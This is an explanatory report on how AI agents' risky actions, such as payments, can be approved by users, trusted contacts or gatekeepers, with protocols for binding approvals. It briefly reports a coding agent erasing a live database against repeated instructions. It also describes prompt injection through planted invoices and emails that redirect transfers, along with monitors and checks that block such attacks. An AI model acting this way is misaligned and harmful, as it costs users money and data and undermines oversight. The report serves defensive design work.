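# Third-party approval of AI agent actions by trusted contacts and organizational gatekeepers

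## Who approves an AI agent's actions today

In third-party approval of AI agent actions, someone other than the user, the person the agent acts for, decides whether the agent may take a risky step. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as paying, sending or deleting through tools and accounts. The third-party approver can be a trusted contact, whom the user has personally named (such as a daughter or an old friend), or a gatekeeper, whose authority comes from an organization (such as an IT administrator or a finance manager). Neither is the usual approver in late 2026. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, two agents sold to the general public, ask the user for approval.

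*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic analysis of who should control automated use of an account, describes the agent as a proxy that exercises privileges the account holder already has. Under this definition, the user can revoke the agent's authority, which never extends beyond what the user could do by hand. This makes third-party approval slightly odd, because a third party who controls only the agent can approve or refuse only the payments that go through it, and the user could still log in and make the same payment.

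Suppose a 74-year-old woman has connected an agent to her email and her bank. An invoice for roof repairs arrives, and the agent prepares to transfer $9,000 to someone she has never paid before. This is a high-risk action, meaning one that could cause large or hard-to-reverse harm. The sum may be a good part of her savings, and if the payee is a thief, she may never get it back. An approval gate is a point at which the agent must stop until an authorized party approves the action. If the transfer reaches a gate today, she is almost certainly the one who must approve it.

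### What dots and Muse can do, and when they ask

Meta announced Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, and has since launched it in the UK. Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a browser. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists sending email, booking travel, filling out forms and negotiating on a person's behalf among Muse's abilities. Muse keeps working after the person closes the app. It has a free tier, so cost will exclude few people.

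OpenAI launched dots three weeks later. A dot also has its own computer and keeps working on a project between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, Plus and Pro subscribers can have one if they are 18 or older and live in a supported region, and various workplace plans also include dots. A dot can connect to over 4,000 apps, according to an OpenAI figure quoted in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a post on another software vendor's blog. Between tasks, a dot uses read-only tools to look through the connected apps for ways to help. When one early tester forgot to invoice a publication, the dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the tester approved.

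That anecdote shows the general pattern in both products. The agent can look at information and prepare an action without asking, but it needs approval before anything leaves the user's control.

Meta and OpenAI both have the user approve each purchase. Meta requires this for Muse even when the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Stripe, the payments company behind Muse's checkout, has the user approve the transaction total in the chat. If a shop does not accept Stripe's Link service, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase, and Muse never receives the underlying payment details. Dots can buy through ChatGPT Wallet, which combines payment tokens with a Face ID check for each purchase, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and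 easy to use'* (2026). OpenAI offered the wallet first to Pro subscribers in the United States.

Approval rules for messages and records are looser. Muse checks with the person before it sends an email, but people also choose how much access it has to each app, such as whether it may only read their mail or also send it for them. Permissions can cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Dots have a similar feature called Custom Rules, where users can set their preferences, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). ChatGPT's general settings for connected apps also distinguish between reading and making changes. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always ask" option, under which ChatGPT asks even before it reads, and an "Allow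 read actions" option, under which it reads without asking.

These rules do not clearly cover the $9,000 transfer. Meta's examples of sensitive actions are emails and purchases. A transfer that the agent fills in on a bank's website is presumably sensitive too, but the launch post does not list it. A card that works for one approved purchase does not help either, because the transfer does not go through the card.

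### Developers and automated reviewers

The approval prompt a user sees is the last of several checks. By then, the developer has trained the model to refuse some requests, built limits into the system around it, and decided which actions need approval. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta did this for its agent, Muse. Meta trained the underlying model to be alert to prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in an email or web page, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction. Meta designed the rest of the system assuming that this training will sometimes fail, so the agent runs in an isolated compartment of its machine and never handles real credentials. Sheasha writes that Muse will still make mistakes, and Meta pays outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

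Limits like these suit harms that look the same for everyone. They help much less with the roof invoice, because a $9,000 payment to a new payee is routine for one household and absurd for another. A developer who writes one rule for millions of people must either block many honest payments or let the dishonest ones through.

An automated reviewer, itself an AI system, is a newer kind of approver that sits between the developer's fixed rules and the user. Muse's reviewer runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but in a separate part of the system, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without passing through this reviewer, called Sentinel. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it, or sends it to the user for approval, and Muse cannot override the result. Other models and classifiers check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats.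 OpenAI also describes "a separate check before dots act."

An automated reviewer has one large advantage over a person because it can examine every action, even the four-hundredth of the day. It could well catch a transfer that the agent prepared only because of a planted instruction. But its evidence is limited. If the invoice is a good forgery and the email thread around it looks ordinary, there may be nothing on the machine to show that the payment is wrong. Sentinel also asks the user about doubtful actions, so much of the protection in hard cases depends on the user's judgment.

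Websites also have a cruder form of control. Axios reports that Resy, the restaurant booking service, has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Zhang and Xu treat this power to refuse as a veto over automated access in general. It determines whether an agent may use the site at all, and nobody at Resy judges individual bookings.

### Which actions people want to approve

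*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) offers some direct evidence on where users would require approval. In the study, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech carried out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can execute commands, edit files and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything like it. The sessions took about 45 minutes and used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent on seven scales from 1 to 5 and wrote down what had seemed most confusing or risky.

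The researchers chose the tasks to differ in privacy, stakes and reversibility. The mean ratings that matter most here were these:

| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
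| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 mentioned this in their comments. They wanted to be asked about the email more than about any other task, a difference that chance would very rarely produce (adjusted p below .003 in each comparison). The students also agreed more about when they wanted to be asked than about how far they trusted the agent. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement in how people rank the tasks to 1 for complete agreement, was .44 for wanting to be asked and .20 for trust.

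Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for when a user accepts that the agent did the job competently but still regrets that it acted without authorization. One participant admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still wanted it to stop before sending. The reaction was milder in the scheduling task, where 8 of the 20 participants were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder.

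Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the students pulled back because the action was irreversible and visible to other people, and that high stakes alone did not have this effect. The evidence about high stakes is weaker than it looks in the table, because in the high-stakes task the agent only named the file to hand in, and the student could check it before submitting. Students also rated the agent's work lowest on the email task, so part of the lost trust may have come from a mediocre email. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and that their design cannot separate the effects of those differences.

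Still, a bank transfer to a stranger is both irreversible and visible to someone outside, so people who want to see an email before it is sent would probably want to see the transfer too. The study is less informative about whether seeing an action first helps people catch mistakes. It measured how much students wanted a confirmation step just after an agent had skipped one, but it didn't give them one and count what they caught. Its 20 young programmers are also very different from a 74-year-old who has to pay for a roof.

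### Three ways the user's approval fails

The woman with the $9,000 invoice might approve a fraudulent transfer because she has stopped reading approval prompts, because she reads this one but cannot judge it, or because someone has deceived her into wanting the payment to go through. These causes need separate treatment because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with many approval requests, until the person accepts most of them unread. Meta's executives told Axios that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve by reflex, and that this can undermine safety. They gave no figure for it. The overall acceptance rate would be hard to interpret, because careful and careless users can have nearly the same one. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a user who reads everything and judges perfectly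 accepts 99.9% of requests, and a user who reads nothing accepts 100%. Measuring fatigue requires knowing how often people accept harmful requests, which can be tested by planting some, or at least how the time they spend on each prompt changes as the number of prompts grows.

The usual remedy is to ask for approval less often. Muse requires approval for more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user authorized them earlier. This caused a problem within weeks of the launch. Matt Robb, a Toronto man selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, had a standing setting that let Muse handle messages. In late September, Muse arranged for a buyer to collect the keyboard at his building, and its reply suggested that he was home. Robb was away and didn't know about the pickup. The buyer left after waiting about 20 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup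 After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), which retells a report in the Guardian. Robb had expected another approval request before any visit. The harm was small, but the problem is general: he had not realized that permission to reply to messages also allowed Muse to make appointments. Finer settings might have helped, but they might also have gone unused. Pochampally and colleagues warn that when the choices get too complex, users may fall back on overly permissive or overly restrictive defaults.

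Suppose the woman reads the prompt carefully. It shows an amount, a name and an account number, but she can't tell from these, or from anything she already knows, whether the account belongs to her roofer. A preview works well for an email because the sender is a good judge of her own email. It helps much less with an account number, a change to a database or a line of code. Pochampally and colleagues argue for having users confirm actions in advance, citing Virk and Liu's finding that people without programming experience often missed critical flaws in AI-generated code analyses even after an explicit warning that the AI makes mistakes. The finding seems at least as good a reason to doubt confirmation screens, because users can miss flaws there too.

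A user who can't judge a payment to a roofer can still hesitate, and might call the roofer, but a user who has been deceived may see no reason to hesitate. Suppose she has been on the phone for two weeks with a man who says he is from her bank's fraud department, and she tells the agent to move her savings somewhere she believes is safe. She reads the prompt carefully, understands it, and approves the transfer. A Face ID check will pass because it only confirms that she is the person approving. An automated reviewer that refers the transfer to her will get the same approval. More detail in the prompt is unlikely to help much, since the caller can tell her in advance what she will see and why she should ignore it.

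The case for a third-party approver gets stronger across these cases. For a user who has stopped reading, the easier fix is fewer and better approval requests, since a second person who receives just as many will presumably tire too. A user who cannot judge the payment needs somebody with the missing knowledge, who might be a relative, an accountant or a good automated reviewer. A deceived user needs somebody whom the deceiver has not reached and who can stop the payment against her wishes. The power to overrule her is valuable here, but it is also the most troubling, because the same person could stop a payment that she wants for good reasons.

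### Approval by a named contact

According to Meta's launch post, Muse sends approval requests to its user, and the post describes no setting for naming anyone else. OpenAI lets users choose what a dot may do on its own. Organizations have more control than trusted contacts do. An administrator can turn off dots in an Enterprise workspace, where they have been on by default since November 18, 2026. Workspace policy can also govern the approval prompts that members see for ChatGPT's connected apps.

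The evidence on trusted contacts therefore has to come largely from analogous cases in which people approve what other people do. Companies require a second signature on large payments, parents approve children's purchases, and banks and relatives step in when an older customer is about to send money to a stranger. Agents differ from the people whose actions are approved in these cases in at least two important ways. An agent can produce requests much faster than a colleague or a child can, so an approver who copes well with two a month may not cope with twenty a day. The approver may also know only what the agent reports about the payment. A daughter whose mother rings about a roof bill can hear that something is off, but a notification reading "roof repair, $9,000" gives her only the agent's summary of an invoice that may be forged.

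## The powers a third party can hold, from being told to deciding

A daughter who gets the notification "roof repair, $9,000" may only be able to call her mother about it. Under other designs, she could stop the payment, or the decision would be hers alone. Companies use "trusted contact" for people with quite different powers, so the name a product uses is a poor guide to what its contacts can do. American brokerages also use the term, for someone the firm may call about a customer.

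A third party can hold four different powers. A third party with notice learns about an action or a danger but has no control over it. One with advice gives an opinion that the user may ignore. One with a veto can stop an action that the user wants but cannot start one. One with substitution decides in the user's place and can start things the user never asked for.

| Power | Who can start the action | Who can stop it | Who can override the third party | What the third party needs to see |
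|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | User | User | There is nothing to override | That something has happened, perhaps only in general terms |
| Advice | User | User | User, by going ahead | Enough to form an opinion |
| Veto | User | User or third party | Nobody at the gate, only someone who can change the rules | Enough to tell a bad action from a good one |
| Substitution | Third party, sometimes also the user | Third party, sometimes also the user | User, by revoking the power, or a court | Whatever the user would have looked at |

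The user counts as starting an action even when her agent prepared it.

Any of these powers can come with a hold, a time-limited stop while someone checks. A hold can look like a veto, but the two differ in what happens if the third party says no or doesn't answer. If the user can still send the payment once the hold ends, the third party can only advise and delay. If the user can never send the payment without the third party's approval, she has a veto, and a strong one, because not answering is enough to block the payment, even if she is just unreachable.

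### Notice: ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began rolling out on May 7, 2026, only notifies the contact. It covers conversations about suicide and self-harm, not payments, but it shows how a large AI company involves a person the user has named.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user names one other adult in the settings, and the feature becomes active only if that person accepts an invitation within a week. Automated systems look for conversations that suggest a serious risk. When they flag one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to get in touch first. A small team of trained people aims to review the situation in under an hour. If the reviewers also see a serious risk, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message with the general reason and a suggestion to check in, but no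 chat details.

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds a protection for the user. If she does not get the warning, the conversation does not go to human review and the contact is not notified. The sample message also says that contacts are not responsible for keeping the person safe. They can't see the conversation, pause it or lock the account, so the notification only lets them do sooner what a worried friend could do anyway.

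A message with so little detail works because the right response is nearly always to call. That could hold for payments too. A daughter who learns only that her mother's agent is about to make an unusually large transfer knows enough to call, without seeing her mother's bank balance. The order of the steps would work badly for payments, though. Warning the account holder first is considerate toward someone in distress, but the warning would also reach a thief who had the phone.

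It is hard to tell how much the feature helps. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The reporter, who used ChatGPT, had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had the reporter's editor. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it during sign-up, and when she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. A trusted-contact feature for agent actions could also go unnoticed if users must find it in a settings menu, and the people who most need it may be among the least likely to look for it.

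### Advice that looks like a veto: Monzo's Trusted Contacts

Monzo, an app-based British bank, has a feature called Trusted Contacts that is much closer to the roof payment. It is part of an optional set of checks called Added Security. The customer sets one daily allowance for bank transfers and another for withdrawals from savings, and anything above the allowance needs a check beyond the usual PIN, fingerprint or face scan. According to Monzo's *How to set up and manage Added Security*, she must set up at least two of three kinds of check: known locations, such as her home; a secret QR code kept away from her phone; and up to three contacts, who must also use Monzo. When a payment needs checking, she has to pass only one of these.

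If she picks the contact, Monzo holds the payment, shows the contact some details, and asks whether it is really her and whether the payment looks safe. This sounds like a veto, and *Monzo unveils three fraud-fighting tools*, Cavaglieri's article for the consumer organization Which?, said Monzo would block a transaction if the customer didn't get the contact's OK, though it also mentioned the backups.

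The contact can only advise. The payment is held while the customer waits for that advice, but the contact can't block it because the customer has backup checks. If the contact says yes, the customer must still confirm the payment. Monzo writes in *A trio of industry-first security tools to help stop fraudsters* that "only you can actually approve a payment." If the contact says no, the bank tells the customer that her contact has doubts, and she can either reconsider or continue with a different check, according to Monzo's *Added Security* page of questions and answers. If she can't use any of the checks she set up, she can record a short video of herself instead.

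Monzo did this deliberately. When a customer on the bank's forum asked whether the feature could enable financial abuse, Chris, Giselle and Priyesh, the product security staff who had announced it there, replied that they had worked with specialist teams on such cases and that no abuser or other third party could gain "blocking privileges" over a customer's money. They added that a contact learns about a payment only if the customer picks that check. A mother who passes the location check at home can therefore send $9,000 without her daughter being told.

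Because any one check is enough, naming a contact gives the customer another way to get a payment approved and doesn't make a payment harder to send. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a 5% chance of getting the QR code and an independent 10% chance of fooling the contact. If either is enough, he succeeds 14.5% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.90). If he needs both, he succeeds 0.5% of the time. The contact would have a veto only if both were required, but then a customer could not move her own money while her contact was asleep.

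Monzo appears to have published no figures on how many customers have named a contact, how often contacts call a payment suspicious, or how many customers then pay anyway. In its account of fraud prevention, Monzo's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) gives results for other tools. Customers reversed more than £372 million of mistaken payments with an undo feature. A tool that temporarily holds transfers in suspected job scams halved the money customers sent in such scams between July 2025 and March 2026. Brief pauses, in which customers can reconsider or get advice, helped Monzo stop 25% more scams. None of these tools requires a named contact. If a pause alone stops some scams, part of any benefit from Trusted Contacts may come from the wait rather than the contact's opinion. To find out, Monzo would have to compare payments that waited equally long with and without that opinion.

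Two details of the design matter for agents. At launch, Added Security covered bank transfers and savings withdrawals but not card payments, and Muse can pay with a single-use virtual card. Monzo checks a scheduled payment only when the customer creates or edits it, not when it falls due. If an agent's approval gate copied that rule, a daughter who had approved a plan to pay the roofer in monthly installments would not see the later payments, even if the roofer had stopped turning up.

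### Substitution: the power of attorney

With a power of attorney, one person (the principal) authorizes another to act in her name. American law often calls the second person an agent or attorney-in-fact, though she need not be a lawyer. In the New York State Senate's *Statutory short form power of attorney* (2021), the principal initials the subjects she wants to hand over, such as banking or real estate. The attorney may spend the principal's money and sell her property without telling her. The attorney must keep records and follow the principal's instructions, or act in her best interest where she has given none. If the principal names two attorneys, they must act together unless she chooses otherwise.

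This is substitution, but the principal keeps her own authority to act. LawHelpMN, a legal-aid site in Minnesota, likewise explains that under that state's rule, whatever the attorney does counts as the principal's own act, but the principal can still act for herself. So a daughter with power of attorney can pay the roofer while her mother is in hospital, but she can't stop her mother from paying a thief. Someone can therefore have the power to decide for another person without having a veto over her, which means the four powers don't form a ranking in which each includes the ones below it.

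The New York form also lets the principal appoint a monitor, who can follow what the attorney does by demanding a copy of the document and a record of every transaction. An AI agent's settings could work the same way, with one of the user's children approving payments and another able to see the list.

Irish law separates the powers more sharply, in rules for adults who think that their capacity to decide is, or may soon be, in question. Such a person can appoint a decision-making assistant, who obtains and explains information and helps her express her wishes. She still makes the decision herself, according to training slides from Ireland's health service, the HSE (2024), so the assistant can only advise. She can also appoint a co-decision-maker. Under the *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, once the two have registered their agreement, a decision it covers is "null and void"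 unless they make it jointly, and a document needs both signatures, so each can veto the other. If a person is unable to make certain decisions, a court appoints a representative to make them for her and lists them in its order, according to *Assisted Decision Making*, a guide from the Irish post office.

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, is considering a way for a trusted person to veto high-value digital payments. Its discussion paper lists additional authentication by such a person as one option. According to Moneylife's *RBI's Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026), this might apply to people aged 70 or over and people with disabilities when they send more than ₹50,000, and they could opt out. These were proposals for public comment, not final rules.

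### The $9,000 transfer, with a thief and with a deceived user

Suppose a thief has the mother's unlocked phone and has watched her type her PIN. He tells her agent to send $9,000 to an account he controls and to describe the payment as a roof repair.

If the daughter is only notified, whether the notice helps depends on timing. The thief has her mother's mobile and doesn't answer when she calls, so she has to reach her mother another way, perhaps through a landline or a neighbor, and then someone has to call the bank. If the money left at once, she may be too late. Holding the transfer for even a few hours would make the same notice much more useful.

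Advice is nearly useless here, because the daughter's opinion appears on the phone that the thief is holding. He would probably still fail under Monzo's rules, since he isn't at the mother's home, doesn't have her QR code and can't record a video with her face, but those identity checks would stop him without the daughter's help. Monzo's marketing page, *Industry-first security you can count on*, describes a trusted contact as one way "to prove it's really you". The daughter is well placed to confirm her mother's identity, which takes one call to the landline, but she is less able to judge whether an account number belongs to a roofer.

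A veto stops the thief if the daughter refuses or, where the agent needs her approval, if she doesn't answer. But she may approve the payment without calling because she knows the roof leaks. An ordinary power of attorney doesn't stop him, because the mother keeps her own authority and he is using it. It may help the daughter deal with the bank in her mother's name afterwards.

Suppose the mother has her phone, and the caller posing as her bank has talked her into sending the $9,000. With notice, the daughter can at least call her, but the call will work only if a daughter with a vague worry can out-argue a man who has had two weeks to prepare her mother for it. Advice at the gate adds a moment of doubt before the money goes, and some people will stop there. If the mother doesn't, Monzo's other checks, which would stop a thief, won't stop her, because she is at home, the QR code is in a drawer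 and the face in the video is hers.

A power of attorney does little to protect the mother, because she can still make the payment herself. The daughter, as her attorney, could try to move the savings out of reach beforehand, but she must follow her mother's instructions, and a deceived mother would presumably tell her to leave the money alone. Only a form of substitution that takes the decision away from the mother, as a court might order, would prevent the transfer.

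The veto helps most in this case, though if it binds only the agent, the mother can still pay through the bank's own app. The daughter could also veto payment to a genuine roofer while rain is coming through the ceiling. That would be a false block, the refusal or delay of a harmless action that the user wanted. Against a thief, a good identity check provides most of the protection without involving the family. The main reason to give a relative a veto is therefore to protect a deceived user, who is also the person most likely to want the relative removed from that role.

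### Who may remove the third party

Suppose the daughter refuses the transfer at 2:00. At 2:01 her mother removes her in the agent's settings. At 2:02 the agent asks again, now needs only the mother's approval, and sends the money. The refusal has delayed the mother by two minutes and may lead to an unpleasant phone call later, which is roughly what would happen if she ignored advice. If a removal takes a week to come into force, the daughter can in effect impose a hold of up to a week, after which her mother can decide alone. A veto can last longer than that only if the user cannot remove the third party on her own.

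A user can normally dismiss the trusted contact she appointed, a problem gatekeepers rarely face because an employee can't usually remove the company's administrator. In ChatGPT, she can remove the contact in the settings, and the contact then gets a brief notification, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. Little is lost by the removal, since the contact had no power to stop anything, and the notification may prompt a call. But a contact who has accepted the role and wants to leave must write to customer support, and the removal can take up to a week, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*.

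Monzo makes customers pass a security check before they change their controls, and the video is enough to pass it. This stops a thief from switching off the protection, but a deceived customer can pass the check as easily as she passes the one on a payment. The opt-out in the Indian proposal would have the same weakness unless it took effect after a delay.

In New York, a principal can revoke a power of attorney at any time and for any reason while she is of sound mind. If she no longer is, a court can remove the person holding the power for acting improperly. After a revocation, a bank may keep relying on the document until it actually learns of the change. Revocation could lag in a similar way for an AI agent connected to several services. A mother who removes her daughter as an approver in the agent's app would want every service that accepts the daughter's approval to be notified promptly.

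A one-day delay before the daughter's removal takes effect might defeat a scam that depends on panic. It would do less against a patient caller, who could have the mother remove her daughter first and mention the transfer a week later. It would help to tell the daughter as soon as her mother requests the removal, so that she can ask why while she still has her veto. The delay would also have to cover other changes that could bypass her, such as raising the amount the agent can send without asking or adding a second contact who approves everything.

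Every day of delay also protects a bad third party. If the daughter is exploiting her mother, the mother needs to be able to remove her quickly, and Monzo's team designed around that danger. The usual defense of a delay is advance consent, in which a person agrees now to be overruled later in stated circumstances. Some evidence suggests that people want help on such terms. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in focus groups who had struggled with suicidal thoughts liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But they were talking about someone to reach out to, and it is much harder to accept someone who can refuse them their own money.

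The daughter may also become unavailable without anyone removing her. If the agent can't pay without her approval and she dies or loses her phone, her mother can no longer make payments through it. Monzo avoids this with its backup checks, but they leave the contact without a veto. The New York form lets the principal name a successor, who takes over only if the first attorney is unable or unwilling to serve. An agent's settings could do the same, provided the mother can't declare her daughter unavailable just for saying no.

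## How an approval request reaches a third person and binds the agent

Suppose the mother has given her daughter a veto over any payment above $500 that the agent makes to someone new, and the agent wants to send the $9,000 for the roof. The request could travel like this:

1. The agent proposes the transfer, which it has no means of making on its own.
2. A program outside the AI model compares the proposal with the family's rules and finds that it needs the daughter's approval.
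3. The program fixes the exact action, including the amount and the payee's account number.
4. The daughter gets a notification on her own phone.
5. She approves or refuses, and the system records her answer.
6. If she approves, the agent receives a credential that lasts a few minutes and works for that transfer only.

*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, shortens this to "prepare, bind, authorize, execute." Engineers have built or specified every step, mostly for companies, but no settled standard covers the whole path. Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025) proposed one in *CHEQ*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols. The draft expired in April 2026.

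### Keeping the rule outside the model

The mother could tell her agent to ask her daughter before paying anyone new more than $500, and the agent would probably obey most of the time. But the model receives her instruction as text, along with the invoice and the emails, and a thief can plant text there too. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) warns that limiting an agent through its prompt can fail in several ways. An agent can also disobey without being attacked. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing.

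A model can move money only by writing a structured request, known as a tool call, that ordinary software carries out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for checking whether the agent has authority for the action before the software acts on the request. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a check that runs before every tool call and makes the call wait for a decision. Planted text may persuade the model to request a transfer, but the request still has to pass the check.

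*LEANGUARD* (2026) measured how much such a check helps when the policy consists of written rules that a program can evaluate exactly. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents built on five fairly small Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls without the checker and none with it. When the checker explained its refusals, the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. On another benchmark, the success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. The attacks that still worked presumably used calls that the policy allowed.

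A family's rules would have such gaps too. An agent that may send $450 without asking can send $9,000 in 20 payments. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such totals among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. *Mandato* (2026) includes quotas in its rules, and its checker permits each call, escalates it to a person, or denies it. It denies any call that no rule covers. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends a similar sorting by impact and reversibility, with a middle tier of actions that go ahead while a person is only notified.

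Where the check runs also matters, because an attacker who takes over the agent's machine may be able to switch off a check that runs there. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts the policy on a separate machine that the agent cannot log in to, and a broker gives the agent access to passwords and keys only after authorization. In the IETF draft *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) considers the arrangement strongest when the system that executes the action, here the bank, verifies the approval. A bank that checks for the daughter's approval doesn't have to trust the agent's software, but the family can't set this up until the bank supports it.

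### Fixing the exact action

An approval of "the roof payment" leaves the agent to fill in the details later. A safer design has the program write out the whole action before it asks anyone. With invented details, the transfer might look like this:

```
{"action": "transfer", "amount": "9000.00", "currency": "USD",
 "from_account": "savings-2210", "to_account": "5550147",
 "to_name": "Hill Roofing"}
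```

The program then computes a cryptographic digest of this text. SHA-256, the usual method, turns a text of any length into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same digest, changing one digit of the text gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. Software can write the same action with its fields in a different order, so both sides must put it into one fixed form before computing the digest. *ZeroGate* (2026), which has a working implementation, does this by sorting the field names.

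In Schrock's design, the daughter's phone uses a private key to sign a record containing the digest. The company routing the request doesn't have this key, so it cannot forge her approval. The record also contains her identifier, the version of the rules in force, the service that should receive the approval, an expiry time, and a nonce (a random number used only once). In Schrock's example, two people must approve a $2.4 million wire transfer within 15 minutes.

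Suppose the daughter approves the transfer at 2:00. At 2:03 the agent reads a planted email announcing that Hill Roofing has changed banks, and it replaces account 5550147 with the thief's, 5550192. The bank computes the digest of the transfer and refuses to pay because it differs from the one the daughter signed. The agent has to ask again, and this time the daughter sees the new account number. The thief also can't reuse her first approval for a second payment to the right account if the bank records the approvals it has accepted.

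The digest protects only the values the program recorded. If the payee field contains the label "roofer" from the bank's saved payees, a thief can change the account behind that label without changing the digest. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes ZTAC, a system that guards against this by looking up the real target before the decision and checking that the action reaches the same target when it runs. In UT Austin's slides, just before execution, the program rechecks everything the approver relied on and starts again if anything has changed.

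None of this helps if the first invoice was forged. The thief's account number was in the action from the start, so the digests match and the bank pays him with the daughter's valid approval. She might have noticed something wrong if her phone had displayed the details, so Schrock requires the phone to build its display from the action itself and not from a separate description. Schrock acknowledges that a correct display doesn't prove she understood it.

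### CIBA, message by message

The approval request still has to reach the daughter's phone. Many services can already ask someone for approval on a separate device through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specified for the OpenID Foundation. CIBA was not designed with AI agents in mind; one of the specification's examples is a bank teller who needs to confirm a customer's identity.

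CIBA builds on OAuth, a standard that lets an app use someone's account with a limited access token instead of the password. The client is the software that wants approval, and the OpenID provider is the server that can check who the user is. They exchange these messages:

1. **Request.** The client contacts the provider directly, proves its own identity, and sends exactly one hint that identifies the user, such as a phone number. It can add a binding message, a short text or code that appears on both devices so that the user can match them.
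2. **Acknowledgment.** The provider replies at once with a request ID that is too long to guess and the number of seconds until the request expires. The specification's example allows 120 seconds.
3. **Decision.** The provider contacts the user's own device, usually a phone. She proves who she is, then approves or refuses.
4. **Delivery.** In poll mode, the client keeps asking for the result, by default no more than once every five seconds, and receives the code `authorization_pending` until there is one. In ping mode, the provider notifies the client that the result is ready to collect. In push mode, it sends the result directly.
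5. **Result.** After an approval, the client gets an access token, and the request ID stops working. A refusal produces the code `access_denied`, and a request that ran out of time produces `expired_token`.

A provider can also require a secret user code with each request, so that a stranger who knows only someone's phone number cannot send that person approval prompts.

*Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, from the login software company Auth0, applies CIBA to an agent trying to buy stock. The agent can do other work while it waits, and it buys only if the user approves.

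CIBA has two shortcomings for the roof payment. It assumes that the person who approves is the person whose account is at stake. If the agent's request identifies the mother, the prompt goes to her own phone. If it identifies the daughter, the provider can establish that the daughter agreed, but CIBA has no rule giving her a say over her mother's savings. The binding message is also a poor description of a payment, because the client writes it, it should be short, and it is meant to help someone match two screens.

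### When the approver does not own the account

To fix this, the system needs a rule that names the daughter as the approver for this kind of payment, a description of the transfer that doesn't come from the agent, and a token that ties her approval to one transfer from her mother's account.

Another IETF draft, *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026), specifies most of what is missing. When the agent asks the bank to send the $9,000, the bank replies that the transfer needs separate approval and attaches a signed challenge stating the amount, the payee and an expiry time. In the draft's own example, a £5,000 payment, the challenge lasts five minutes. The agent passes the challenge to an app, which forwards it to an authorization server. The server checks the bank's signature, works out who must approve, and asks that person. If she agrees, the server issues a token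 with the same transaction number as the challenge. The agent takes the token to the bank, which makes the transfer only if the token matches the challenge.

The agent passes on the challenge but may not reword it. It can add its own description, which the app must treat as advisory. The daughter therefore bases her decision on the bank's description of the transfer, whereas the notification "roof repair, $9,000" would have given her only the agent's description. The server, not the agent, chooses the approver under its own policy, so the mother would have to register her daughter there beforehand. Rosomakho doesn't specify how the server sends the request to the approver, but CIBA could deliver it to the daughter's phone.

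The design is still changing. The June version of IETF's *Txn Challenge* (2026) replaces the special transaction token with an ordinary OAuth access token whose details describe the approved operation.

### Standing credentials and signed mandates

If the daughter had to approve every grocery order, she would soon stop reading the requests. A family would need a standing approval for routine actions and a separate approval for each exception.

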